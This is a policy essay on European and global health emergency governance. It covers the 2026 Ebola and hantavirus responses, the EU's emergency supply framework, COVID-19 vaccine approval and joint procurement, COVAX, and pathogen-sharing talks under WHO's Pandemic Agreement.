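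Two outbreaks tested the wider system in May 2026. *EU toolbox against health threats at home and beyond* (Leclerc, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes how the EU used existing tools against both. On 2 May health authorities learned of severe respiratory illness among passengers on a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. The cause was Andes hantavirus. Four days later Spain asked for help through the civil protection mechanism, and the EU's emergency centre helped to evacuate the people on board.

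After WHO declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May, the Health Security Committee held a special meeting on 20 May, according to the European Commission's *Summary report* (2026). On 22 May, the same day that WHO issued its temporary recommendations, the committee issued a common opinion on precautions in Europe and the screening of departing travellers in the affected countries. ECDC activated the EU Health Task Force and sent experts to Africa.

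The political response was slower. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, put IPCR into monitoring, its lowest mode, on 1 June, and health ministers met by video on 5 June (Council of the EU, *Update on the recent Ebola Bundibugyo Virus (BVD) outbreak in Central Africa*, 2026). Monitoring meant a shared page for information. Since Europe then had no cases, a higher level would have served little purpose.

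The EU also gave far more help than it had promised in the first weeks. By 22 July it had mobilised over €200 million and flown more than 650 tonnes of supplies to the region, according to *EU response to Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

None of this required the EU to recognise an emergency, and Leclerc lists neither such a recognition nor the supply framework among the tools in use. The legal test would have been hard to meet anyway. When a health worker who had caught Ebola in Congo was about to become Europe's fourth imported case, ECDC's *Risk to general population remains very low following fourth imported Ebola case* (2026) still assessed the risk to the general population as very low.

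The Commission was therefore probably right not to recognise an emergency. The 2026 response also shows that the EU can send experts and activate IPCR without recognising an emergency, although the regulation lists both among the effects of recognition. The power to recognise an emergency matters chiefly for medicines and supplies within Europe. Nobody yet knows how long it takes to get from an alert to recognition, a Council decision, the board's first meeting and a signed contract.

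### What the evaluations found

When the Commission reviewed HERA in March 2025, it could conclude little about the emergency framework because there was "formally no action to assess". The study behind the review drew on 117 usable survey responses, nine interviews and a public consultation. Much of the debate was about HERA's institutional position. Parliament wanted to make it an independent agency and later proposed putting it under ECDC as a separate entity, while twelve governments asked the Commission in February 2025 to keep HERA's structure. The Council had called in June 2024 for a thorough evaluation of the whole system and a clearer division of labour.

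Regulation 2022/2371 required the Commission to evaluate the alert system and the Health Security Committee by the end of 2024. That December, consultants were still collecting survey responses for the study, including one from the European doctors' organisation CPME (2024). A late evaluation does little harm in a quiet year, but it would matter more if a new crisis began before anyone had corrected the faults in the response to the last one.

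National preparations have had closer scrutiny. Every three years, ECDC assesses how well each country has put its crisis plan into practice. The government then has nine months to respond with an action plan and must give reasons if it rejects a recommendation. The first round ended this autumn. ECDC's *First public health emergency preparedness assessments across Europe* (2026) reports strong commitment, but also problems that many countries share. In early December, Euronews' *Europe is not ready for the next pandemic, experts warn* (2026) reported that experts still considered Europe unready for the next pandemic.

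Leclerc's main criticism of the EU's arrangements is that too many bodies share the work. ECDC, the medicines agency, HERA, several other Commission departments, the Health Security Committee and various Council groups are all involved. One commissioner is responsible for health and another for pandemic preparedness and HERA. In a crisis, each additional body brings expertise but also requires another meeting, and a government may not know which to contact first.

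The Commission responded by adopting a crisis plan in November 2025 that sets out, among other things, how it would recognise an emergency. Research on COVID-19 suggests that a plan may not be enough. *Analysing the performance of multilateral organizations facing major crises* (Ayuso, 2023) cites a comparison of WHO, the EU, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The comparison found that an organisation's freedom to act on its own was "often more important than having ready-made plans for emergencies". On that view, the Commission's power to recognise an emergency before the vote matters more than its plan. The two can support each other, though, because officials will use such a power sooner if they have rehearsed it.

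### A Parliament without a vote

Critics of Article 122 object that it cuts out the European Parliament, the only EU institution that citizens elect directly. The Council can commit large sums and change the rules for buying medical goods, and Parliament cannot amend or reject the measures. Parliament has complained about the same article in other fields. In 2025 it took the Council to court over a €150 billion programme of defence loans that the Council had adopted without Parliament's involvement.

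The history of the health framework strengthens the objection. The Commission proposed it in September 2021, and the Council adopted it thirteen months later, on 24 October 2022. That is a long time for an emergency measure, and Parliament could have debated and voted on it in that time. It was doing so with Regulation 2022/2371. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2371 on serious cross-border threats to health* recounts that Parliament and the Council reached an informal deal on that regulation in June 2022. The ordinary procedure for the regulation had started ten months before the Commission proposed the framework, but the EU published both laws on the same day, 6 December 2022. Leaving Parliament out did not bring the supply framework into force any sooner than the regulation it depends on.

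Defenders of the framework can point to limits in its text. It lapses after six months unless the Council renews it, and it ends as soon as the emergency does. The Commission must regularly inform Parliament about supplies and production, and Parliament sends an observer to the Health Crisis Board. In 2020 the three institutions also agreed on a separate procedure for examining the budgetary effects of major proposals under Article 122, and the Council of the EU (2021) noted that it would consider the outcome before adopting the framework. The measures themselves concern purchases, factories and research, so they threaten civil liberties far less than a lockdown would.

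These limits make it hard for the framework to become permanent by accident, but they mostly just let Parliament observe. Its observer has no vote and may attend only when the board's own rules allow it. The Council can renew the framework any number of times, and Parliament learns of each renewal but cannot stop it. The regulation required a review by 2024, but there was nothing to examine, so the review has not provided a check either.

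The EU already has a procedure that combines speed with a parliamentary veto. Regulation 2022/2371 lets the Commission adopt certain technical rules, such as those on how the Early Warning and Response System (EWRS) handles personal data, and in urgent cases these apply immediately. Parliament and the Council then normally have two months to object, and the Commission must repeal the rules if either does. If Parliament had been given a similar right over the supply framework, the Council could still have acted within days, and Parliament would have had a vote before the first six months were over. The Council would probably have needed a different treaty article to create that right, and would have had to share a power it now holds alone.

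## Approving and buying COVID-19 vaccines at speed

In 2020 the EU did not yet have the two emergency laws it adopted in 2022, but it authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine 76 days after its regulator began reviewing the data. By then the European Commission had ordered more than a billion doses of various vaccines for the 27 member states. The regulator saved time by changing the order of its work, and the Commission saved time by persuading governments to let a few officials bargain for all of them. COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world, was much less successful.

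### Reviewing data as they arrive

A drug company normally finishes its trials, puts the results into one file and applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU. EMA's experts have up to 210 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. The Commission, which grants the authorisation, can take about two more months. The whole process often lasts more than a year.

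In a rolling review, the company sends each set of data as soon as it is ready, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses it while the trials continue. EMA keeps this method for emergencies because its experts have to go through the file several times, and that work is wasted if the vaccine fails its trial.

EMA began a rolling review of Comirnaty, BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine, on 6 October 2020. This let it study the laboratory results and the manufacturing process before the companies announced the final results of their main trial on 18 November. When they formally applied on 1 December, EMA (2020) expected to give an opinion within weeks, which was possible only because it had already reviewed some of the data.

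| Date | Decision on Comirnaty |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2020 | EMA starts its rolling review |
| 1 December | BioNTech and Pfizer apply for EU authorisation |
| 2 December | Britain authorises temporary use |
| 11 December | The United States authorises emergency use |
| 21 December | EMA recommends the vaccine and the Commission authorises it |
| 31 December | WHO adds the vaccine to its emergency list |

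EMA's committee had planned to decide on 29 December but brought its meeting forward by eight days as other countries approved the vaccine, PMLiVE reported. The Commission consulted the member states and granted the authorisation the same day (European Commission, 2020). The 76 days include weeks in which the main trial was still running, so they are not strictly comparable with the usual 210. The decision came 20 days after the formal application.

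The EU gave Comirnaty a conditional marketing authorisation. Regulators may grant one on less complete data than usual if the benefit of having the medicine at once clearly outweighs the risk of the missing data. The company must then supply the rest by set deadlines. BioNTech, for instance, had to keep reporting results from the main trial, which was to follow participants for two years. These duties are legally binding, and the authorisation takes effect in all member states at the same time (EMA, *Update on assessment of the BioNTech and Pfizer BNT162b2 vaccine marketing authorisation*, 2020). It lapses after a year unless the Commission renews it, which gives the company a strong reason to deliver the data. Comirnaty received an ordinary authorisation in October 2022.

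RAPS (2020), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported critics' complaints that EMA was slower than the British and American regulators. Those regulators had allowed the use of an unlicensed vaccine, whereas the EU issued a licence with conditions. The EU decided 19 days after Britain, at a time when COVID-19 was killing roughly 3,000 people a day in the EU. But an earlier decision would have saved far fewer people than that figure suggests, because little vaccine was available. The companies were to deliver the EU's first 200 million doses gradually, by September 2021.

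The continuing duties soon proved useful with another vaccine. In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. EMA examined the reports and concluded within days that the benefits still outweighed the risks. On 7 April it had the clots listed as a very rare side effect. The pauses also showed that, despite the common authorisation, each government still decided for itself whether to use the vaccine. Regulators could make similar provisional decisions on AI models, as long as the developer can still withdraw them.

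Many poorer countries do not have a regulator that can assess a new vaccine in weeks. WHO's Emergency Use Listing is meant to help them. During a health emergency, WHO's experts examine the available data on an unlicensed vaccine, test or treatment, along with the maker's plans for monitoring it. The maker must promise to complete its studies. UN agencies can buy a listed product, and national regulators can rely on the listing for their own decisions, although it is not a licence.

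WHO could list Comirnaty ten days after the EU decision because it drew on EMA's work. It took longer to list the AstraZeneca vaccine made by the Serum Institute of India, which poorer countries depended on most. India authorised it on 3 January 2021, and WHO listed it on 15 February. The first COVAX shipment reached Ghana nine days later, eleven weeks after Britain started vaccinating.

### Letting a few negotiate for all

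European governments had no comparable system for buying vaccines together. An earlier scheme for joint purchases was too slow, and the rules on emergency aid did not let the Commission buy on governments' behalf. The Council changed those rules in April 2020, but the Commission had no plan yet for using its new power. In May, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands started negotiating as a group, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses.

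After the scramble for masks in March 2020, smaller EU countries had good reason to fear that the large ones would buy vaccines first. On 12 June the health ministers agreed to act jointly. The Commission approved an agreement with the member states on 18 June and took over the talks with AstraZeneca for all 27. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020) sets out the agreement's rules.

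A steering board with a senior official from each country oversaw the purchases. The Commission and a member state with experience of vaccine production co-chaired it. A much smaller team negotiated with manufacturers. The agreement provided for experts from six countries with vaccine factories, but seven countries took part: Germany, Spain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The team split into groups of two national representatives and some Commission officials, and each group dealt with one manufacturer. Talks with a manufacturer could start once four countries supported them.

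The board could guide the negotiators, but the Commission kept "exclusive responsibility over the process", according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18.6.2020 approving the agreement with Member States* (2020). The Commission had to seek independent scientific advice before deciding on a contract. The EU made the down payments, which helped manufacturers build production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The countries bought the doses themselves and divided them by population.

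Some contracts gave countries only an option to buy vaccines. If a contract would oblige them to buy, the Commission first had to send every government the detailed terms. Each government then had five working days to opt out, and any that did not reply was bound by the contract.

If the Commission sent out the terms on a Thursday, a government that disliked the price had until the end of the following Thursday to opt out. Opting out left it outside the contract but did not stop the others from signing. A ministry also could not delay the purchase by failing to answer.

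In May 2021, Hungary used its right to opt out of the largest contract, with Pfizer and BioNTech, while the other 26 countries went ahead. Opting out works for vaccines because one country can decline them without affecting the others' doses. It would work less well for a common ban on hosting a dangerous AI model, because a single country that opted out could keep supplying the model to the rest.

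The five days were also a government's last chance to withdraw from the purchase. Poland stopped accepting doses from Pfizer in 2022, when demand had collapsed, and Pfizer sued in 2023. An emergency purchase can therefore bind a country long after the emergency has eased.

Participating countries also agreed not to start their own advance purchases of the same vaccine from the same manufacturer. Otherwise, a rich country could have outbid the others and received its doses first. A country that opted out could negotiate separately, but only after the EU had signed its contract. The ban covered only manufacturers the EU was dealing with, so Hungary was free to buy Russian and Chinese vaccines.

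The agreement set no penalty for breaking this rule, and the rule was soon in doubt. In September 2020 Germany reached a preliminary deal with BioNTech for 30 million extra doses. When the deal became known, the Commission insisted that parallel negotiations were not allowed, but it took no action against Germany.

Setting up the arrangement also took longer than the June date suggests. More than six weeks later, one country had still not completed its national approval of the agreement, according to the European Commission's *Steering Board meeting, 31 July 2020* (2020). Governments that agree such rules before a crisis can finish their national approvals before the rules are needed. The 2022 framework for medical supplies removes part of this delay.

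### What the auditors found

By November 2021 the Commission had signed eleven contracts with eight manufacturers, for up to 4.6 billion doses at an expected cost of €71 billion. By the end of that year 80 per cent of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated. The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) credits the joint system with securing a wide range of vaccines, but criticises its late start and weak early contracts.

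The steering board began work on 18 June 2020, 140 days after WHO declared an international emergency. Britain had set up its vaccine taskforce on 17 April, and the United States had announced its programme, Operation Warp Speed, on 15 May. Both had brought in experts on supply chains and logistics. The Commission had not considered beforehand what skills its negotiators would need, and governments could send anyone they liked to the steering board.

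That may help explain why the negotiators concentrated on price, liability and delivery dates but did not examine whether manufacturers could produce what they promised. The formal call for tenders was supposed to test this, but it came after the two sides had informally settled the main terms, and companies had about ten days to reply. The auditors found that the call added nothing to those terms in the first nine contracts.

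In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered 30 million doses to the EU instead of 120 million, and its contract had no specific remedy for delays. The Commission sued in Brussels, and in June the court found that the company had deliberately breached the contract by reserving two factories for Britain. Britain's five contracts had no penalties for late delivery either, but four gave it some form of priority. None of the eight contracts the EU signed before the vaccines were authorised had such a clause.

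An earlier start might have helped the EU get better terms, but Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen also had production problems that no contract could have fully offset. The negotiators learned from the first contracts, and several later ones gave discounts for late deliveries, while two gave the EU priority from 2022. The auditors recommended that the Commission write down these lessons and test its purchasing system in exercises, because it had not planned to compare itself with other buyers or run a simulation.

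In March 2021 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen conducted the preliminary talks for the largest contract, with Pfizer and BioNTech, without the joint negotiating team. The auditors found that this went against the Commission's own decision of June 2020. It was the only contract negotiated this way. The steering board had also agreed to plan a meeting with scientific advisers on the strategy for 2022, but the meeting never took place.

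The board saw the terms on 9 April and agreed to go ahead. The contract, signed in May, covered 900 million doses with an option on 900 million more, which together made up almost two-fifths of all the doses in the eleven contracts. The Commission said it relied on Pfizer and BioNTech because they had delivered reliably, which was a serious argument after the trouble with AstraZeneca. But when the auditors asked for records of the talks and any scientific advice behind them, the Commission did not provide any.

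### The redacted contracts and the text messages

In 2021, members of the European Parliament and private citizens asked for the COVID-19 vaccine contracts. The Commission published them with many passages blacked out and withheld the names of the negotiators who had declared that they had no conflicts of interest. In July 2024 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, partly annulled the Commission's refusals to disclose this information (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access*, 2024).

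The court found that the Commission had not shown how publishing the indemnity clauses would harm the manufacturers. Under these clauses, governments would reimburse a company if it had to pay damages for a defective vaccine. The court also held that people could check for conflicts of interest only if they knew the negotiators' names and positions. But the European Commission (2024) pointed out that the court accepted keeping other passages secret, including those on production sites and delivery schedules.

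The Commission appealed in September 2024 and had still not released the documents in March 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Rule of law?’ European Commission defies court order* (2026). The court had annulled the refusals, so the Commission had to decide again, and an appeal does not normally suspend a ruling. In June 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the EU's highest court, proposed rejecting the appeal, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled yet.

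A second case concerned text messages between von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. A New York Times journalist asked for them, and the Commission replied that it did not have them. On 14 May 2025, the General Court annulled this refusal too. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Access to documents* (2025), the Commission had relied on assumptions and changing information. It had not explained where it had searched, whether anyone had deleted the messages, or whether von der Leyen had replaced her phone.

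Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission promised a new decision with a fuller explanation. According to Eccles (2025), the Commission let the deadline for an appeal pass. It later explained to the newspaper in writing why it had not released the messages, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Pfizergate*. The newspaper won its case but did not obtain the messages. Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) calls the judgment a missed opportunity to update the rules on public access to documents for instant messaging.

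The European Public Prosecutor's Office has also been investigating the vaccine purchases since 2022. Cavalli (2026) complained in *Pfizergate, la Procura Ue aspetta ancora di sentire von der Leyen* that the office was still waiting to hear from von der Leyen in late October 2026. This is not evidence of wrongdoing. Nobody has shown that the talks produced a bad contract, but nobody can rule that out without records of the talks.

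Some secrecy was reasonable while the Commission was bargaining with several companies at once. By the time the courts became involved, that reason had largely disappeared, and the courts could no longer change the purchases. A rule could have required the negotiators to keep a record of every contact and open it to auditors at once and to the public after a fixed period. Following it would have taken them hardly any time in 2021.

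### COVAX and the countries at the back of the queue

Gavi, a public-private alliance founded in 2000, pays for vaccines in poorer countries. In 2020 it took on purchasing for COVAX, which it led with WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund for vaccine research. Richer countries could buy doses through COVAX with their own money, while donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

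Gavi's board makes the main decisions. Donor governments and developing countries each hold five of its 28 seats. The others belong to WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, vaccine manufacturers, researchers, civil society, independent experts and Gavi's chief executive, who has no vote. The board looks for consensus but can vote if it has to.

For *The Political Dynamics of Decision-Making in Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance (GAVI)*, Jung (2023) observed Gavi's meetings in 2020 and 2021 and interviewed people involved. She found that the most powerful members did not simply get their way, and that members often looked beyond the interests of the group they represented. Repeated contact, in and outside meetings, made consensus possible even between members whose interests seemed opposed.

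The board relied heavily on Gavi's secretariat, whose staff could influence decisions through their expertise, knowledge of the rules and consultations with members before a meeting. Such consultations help a large board decide quickly, because members can settle many objections in advance. But some members complained that the secretariat consulted them too little and gave them unclear information. A member with few staff of its own will struggle to challenge a proposal that arrives late or is hard to follow.

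The board gave part of the work to smaller committees. It set up a Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee to handle purchases whose terms were too confidential to share with the full board, which included vaccine manufacturers. According to Jung, the board's decision to create a temporary steering committee was among the most controversial of the period. There was also a dispute over whether poorer countries should share the cost of their vaccines.

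The board also argued over the Humanitarian Buffer, a reserve of up to 5 per cent of COVAX doses for refugees and other people government programmes did not reach. It approved the reserve in March 2021, but the first doses arrived only in November. One obstacle was that manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, which aid organisations, unlike governments, could not offer.

National governments, rather than COVAX's board, made the decisions that hurt COVAX most. Watal's *Improving Global Governance of Pandemic Response* recounts that rich countries had reserved most of the early supply of mRNA vaccines, such as Comirnaty, before COVAX could buy any. India then restricted exports during its second wave in 2021, which delayed deliveries, particularly to Africa. COVAX delivered fewer than a billion doses by the end of that year, less than half its target. In November 2023, about 80 per cent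 of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with 33 per cent in low-income countries. By then, hesitancy and weak health services were also limiting vaccination in low-income countries.

Unlike the EU, COVAX let its members make their own deals with the same manufacturers. Rich countries would probably not have joined otherwise. The EU's own purchases added to the competition for doses. In its June 2020 agreement, the EU promised to promote vaccines as a global public good, but it offered other countries only the doses its members did not need. The EU could therefore still outbid countries such as Malawi, even though the agreement stopped Germany from outbidding smaller members such as Malta.

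Watal proposes a small, well-funded body to buy vaccines, tests and treatments for low- and middle-income countries in the next pandemic. She considers a single buyer for all countries impractical. Her plan is more realistic than COVAX's original ambition, and a buyer with money ready on the first day could place orders much earlier. But it would still bid against richer governments and could do little if a country with vaccine factories stopped exports.

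## Sharing virus samples and genetic data

The EU and COVAX could order vaccines in 2020 because scientists had read and published the new virus's genome, its full genetic code. WHO's regulations require governments to report an outbreak within days, but do not expressly require them to share the virus or its genome. Governments have argued about such sharing since 2006. They have agreed on terms for pandemic influenza but not for other diseases, and the dispute is now holding up the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025.

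### Samples and sequences

A sample is physical material, such as a swab from a patient or a tube of virus grown from it. Moving one across a border takes refrigeration, permits and a secure laboratory at each end. A sequence is the order of the chemical letters in the virus's genome, and a machine reads it from the sample. The genome of the COVID-19 virus has about 30,000 letters, which fit in an email.

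Scientists can design a test or an mRNA vaccine from the sequence alone, but they need the virus itself to find out how well antibodies against older strains work on a new one. When Indonesia offered to share its bird flu sequences in 2008, the virologist Richard Webby called scientists' ability to predict such properties from sequences "embarrassingly poor", according to CIDRAP News' *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data*. Predictions have since improved, but laboratories still check new tests and vaccines against real virus.

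Sharing carries risks because a virus sample can escape from a laboratory and a genetic sequence can be used to rebuild the virus. In early 2020, Swiss scientists rebuilt the COVID-19 virus within a week of receiving made-to-order pieces of DNA. Governments and scientists also have self-interested reasons to hold back. A government may fear travel bans or want something in exchange, and a scientist may want to publish first.

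### Indonesia stops sending viruses

For half a century, national laboratories sent influenza viruses to a WHO network without charge. The network tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. In December 2006 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its H5N1 samples.

An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified viruses from the network without the supplying countries' consent. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) points out that WHO's own guidelines required a country's consent before its samples left the network. Western companies then offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which it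 could not afford for more than 220 million people.

Indonesia argued that it owned the viruses found on its territory. It based this claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives states control over their biological resources. Fidler finds the comparison strained, because the treaty protects plants and animals that countries want to conserve, whereas everyone wanted to get rid of H5N1.

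But Indonesia had not broken any clear rule either. The regulations that took effect in June 2007 require states to send WHO "public health information" about a possible emergency. The United States and WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, argued that this included samples. Others read "information" to mean facts, not virus samples. The 2024 amendments did not settle the question.

The refusal got results quickly. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccine. In May the World Health Assembly asked Chan to set up an international stockpile and to work out fairer terms for sharing. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but talks in November failed. Two years later, Taipei Times (2009) reported that Indonesia's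 new health minister still wanted a global agreement before sharing again.

Fairness was not Indonesia's only motive. Siti Fadilah Supari, the minister who stopped sharing the samples, also suggested that the United States might turn them into biological weapons, and some Indonesian officials thought she was distracting people from other failures. Still, the complaint about vaccines was sound. Elbe argues that rich countries had made the viruses valuable by treating H5N1 as a threat to their security and rushing to stockpile vaccine. No H5N1 pandemic followed, so nobody knows how much harm withholding the samples might have done.

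### Contracts for pandemic influenza

Poorer countries again had trouble getting vaccine during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which strengthened Indonesia's case. In May 2011, almost four and a half years after Indonesia's refusal, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic but not seasonal flu.

The framework works through two standard contracts. The first applies to laboratories in WHO's network, which accept it when they join. It lets them pass viruses to one another, and neither the sender nor the recipient should seek patents on them. The second is between WHO and anyone outside the network who wants a virus. A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of these six commitments:

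- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced
- reserve at least 10 per cent of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license it to them, or to WHO, without royalties.

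Makers of tests and other products accept one commitment from a similar list, while universities need only consider contributing. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year between them, which was originally half the network's estimated running costs.

The framework does not bind states, but its contracts bind the companies that sign them, and disputes can go to binding arbitration. A company signs when it wants a virus, which may be years before a pandemic, so WHO does not have to bargain for doses while rich governments are bidding for them. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed. But no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009 to test their promises, and a government could still block exports of the doses, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

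The contracts also have a gap, because a company has to sign only if it wants a physical virus. If it can make its vaccine from a published sequence, it owes WHO nothing under the second contract. This mattered less in 2011, when vaccine makers usually started from a virus that WHO's laboratories had prepared.

### Two weeks with the COVID-19 genome

Several Chinese laboratories had most or all of the COVID-19 genome before the public saw any of it.

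| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2019 | Lili Ren, Institute of Pathogen Biology, Beijing | Sent an almost complete genome to GenBank, an American public database |
| 2 January 2020 | Wuhan Institute of Virology | Completed a full genome |
| 3 January | China's National Health Commission | Told laboratories not to publish results on the virus without permission |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team, Shanghai | Completed a genome, told the authorities and sent it to GenBank |
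| 9 January | China | Announced that the cause was a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | Edward Holmes, University of Sydney | Published Zhang's genome on a website for virologists |
| 12 January | China | Shared genomes with WHO |

Holmes, who had worked with Zhang for years, asked him to release the genome, and Zhang agreed by phone. The Chinese government had not given permission. On 12 January the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

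GenBank received a nearly complete genome from Ren two weeks before Holmes published Zhang's, but its staff handled the submission as routine. They asked her for missing technical details, received no reply and deleted the submission on 16 January. The public learned of it only in 2024, through a committee of the US Congress. The Chinese order does not explain why the genome stayed hidden. An emergency system therefore needs people who can recognise an urgent file when it arrives, as well as a rule requiring someone to send it.

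Tests and vaccine work moved quickly after publication. On 13 January WHO published instructions for a test that German scientists had designed, Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine. The first volunteer received that vaccine on 16 March. David Reddy, who heads an international federation of drug companies, said the open release "worked incredibly well", according to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). It did work well, but only because Zhang was willing to act without permission.

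Releasing the genome earlier might not have brought the vaccine forward by as many days, because trials and manufacturing took most of the time. It would have helped more with testing. Infections were probably doubling about once a week, but only a few laboratories had the genome, and hospitals elsewhere had no specific test for the virus.

### What the Pandemic Agreement would add

The Pandemic Agreement is meant to extend the bargain over influenza to other diseases and to genetic sequences. Article 12, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets up a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would rapidly share samples and sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic and, "on an equal footing", the benefits, including vaccines, drugs, tests and money. An annex is to set out the details. All parts of the system must start at the same time,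 so access cannot begin before benefit-sharing does.

The main promise is that in a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm under WHO's regulations, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests it makes against the disease, as it makes them. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that share, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. If a company made 50 million doses in a month, WHO would get 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. WHO would distribute the products by risk and need. Because WHO would receive a share of current production, it would avoid the long wait that COVAX faced behind countries with earlier orders.

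These percentages would not have applied to the 2026 Ebola outbreak, because WHO never classed it as a pandemic emergency. For lesser international emergencies, the agreement requires contracts on access to vaccines, drugs and tests but leaves the quantities to the annex. The annex must also define which manufacturers count as participating.

### Contracts before access

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two complete models that negotiators were considering in July 2026. The Africa Group wants countries or regional centres to keep control of their samples and raw data. Before getting access, a manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the country or centre and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The European Union would instead link existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different kinds of access for different users.

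Both models include binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays with any sequence made from it, so others can trace its origin and use. The dispute is mainly about when obligations begin and how much of the contract governments should write in advance. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that Indonesia's delegate argued at the September 2026 talks that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had promised. The EU's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach".

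The EU has a good practical argument. Most people who download a sequence are not preparing to sell a vaccine, and if they must all accept a full commercial contract, research will slow when speed matters most. Small companies may also look for the data elsewhere. But developing countries waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, and a promise to negotiate later would leave them in the same position.

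James Love, who directs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and imposing the obligations when a company seeks authorisation for a product or sells it (*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, 2026). He argues that withholding a pathogen gives a country little leverage, because companies can often get it from another source, and that proving which sequence a company used may be impossible.

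The Zika epidemic supports him on the first point. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that Brazil's laws on biological material held up access to samples in 2016. The negotiations became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it themselves. In November, Pakistan's delegate replied to this kind of argument that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

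Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objects that years later companies could refuse to sign. Love's plan would work best in large markets that companies cannot afford to lose. A poor country that refused to authorise a vaccine would mostly hurt its own people, so the plan depends on rich governments imposing the obligations on companies to benefit others.

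### Who shares, and how soon

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators agree on the order of steps when a country finds a dangerous pathogen. The country identifies the pathogen and assesses the risk, then notifies WHO, then makes samples and sequences available through designated laboratories or databases. Negotiators have not agreed whether any of these steps would be legally required.

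Many countries, particularly rich ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen and to share it with others in the system on request. The EU worries that a country might keep quiet about a pathogen because it poses no immediate risk. Others want to notify WHO only if a risk assessment justifies it, because scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations, where nobody is in danger. A deadline that starts at identification is easier to check, but it would produce many reports that need no response. Governments could require a short private notice within 24 hours and full sharing only after an assessment.

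How secret to keep the data is a separate decision from how quickly to share it. The agreement calls for both open access to data and traceability, which conflict if anyone can download a sequence anonymously. Registration would identify users without making them wait for approval, but it would not stop them from passing on copies, and the system would still need a way to check who was registering.

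Fidler described one reading of WHO's regulations under which countries would have to share virus samples for risk assessment but could still negotiate over vaccines made from them. This division is attractive because no country should have to wait for a contract to learn how dangerous a virus is. It is hard to maintain with genetic sequences, since a company can use the same file to assess the risk and to develop a vaccine. It may be easier with AI, where a coordinating body could test some models on the developer's computers without receiving the weights.

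### An agreement that nobody can sign

The Pandemic Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex. The Assembly accepted this condition in May 2025 because governments could agree on the rest of the text but not on Article 12's details. Once open for signature, the agreement takes effect thirty days after the sixtieth ratification.

The annex was due a year later, but on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year, with the option of a special session if they finished early. They met again in July, September and November. The November round ended on the 13th without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the target of May 2027. Negotiators had not reached agreement by early December.

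Even if negotiators meet that target, the treaty will probably not take effect before 2029. WHO's tobacco convention, the only earlier treaty adopted under the same article of its constitution, took 21 months to take effect after adoption and needed only forty ratifications. Under the resolution adopting the new treaty, governments are only asked to follow its provisions voluntarily if WHO declares a pandemic emergency before it takes effect (WHO (2025)).

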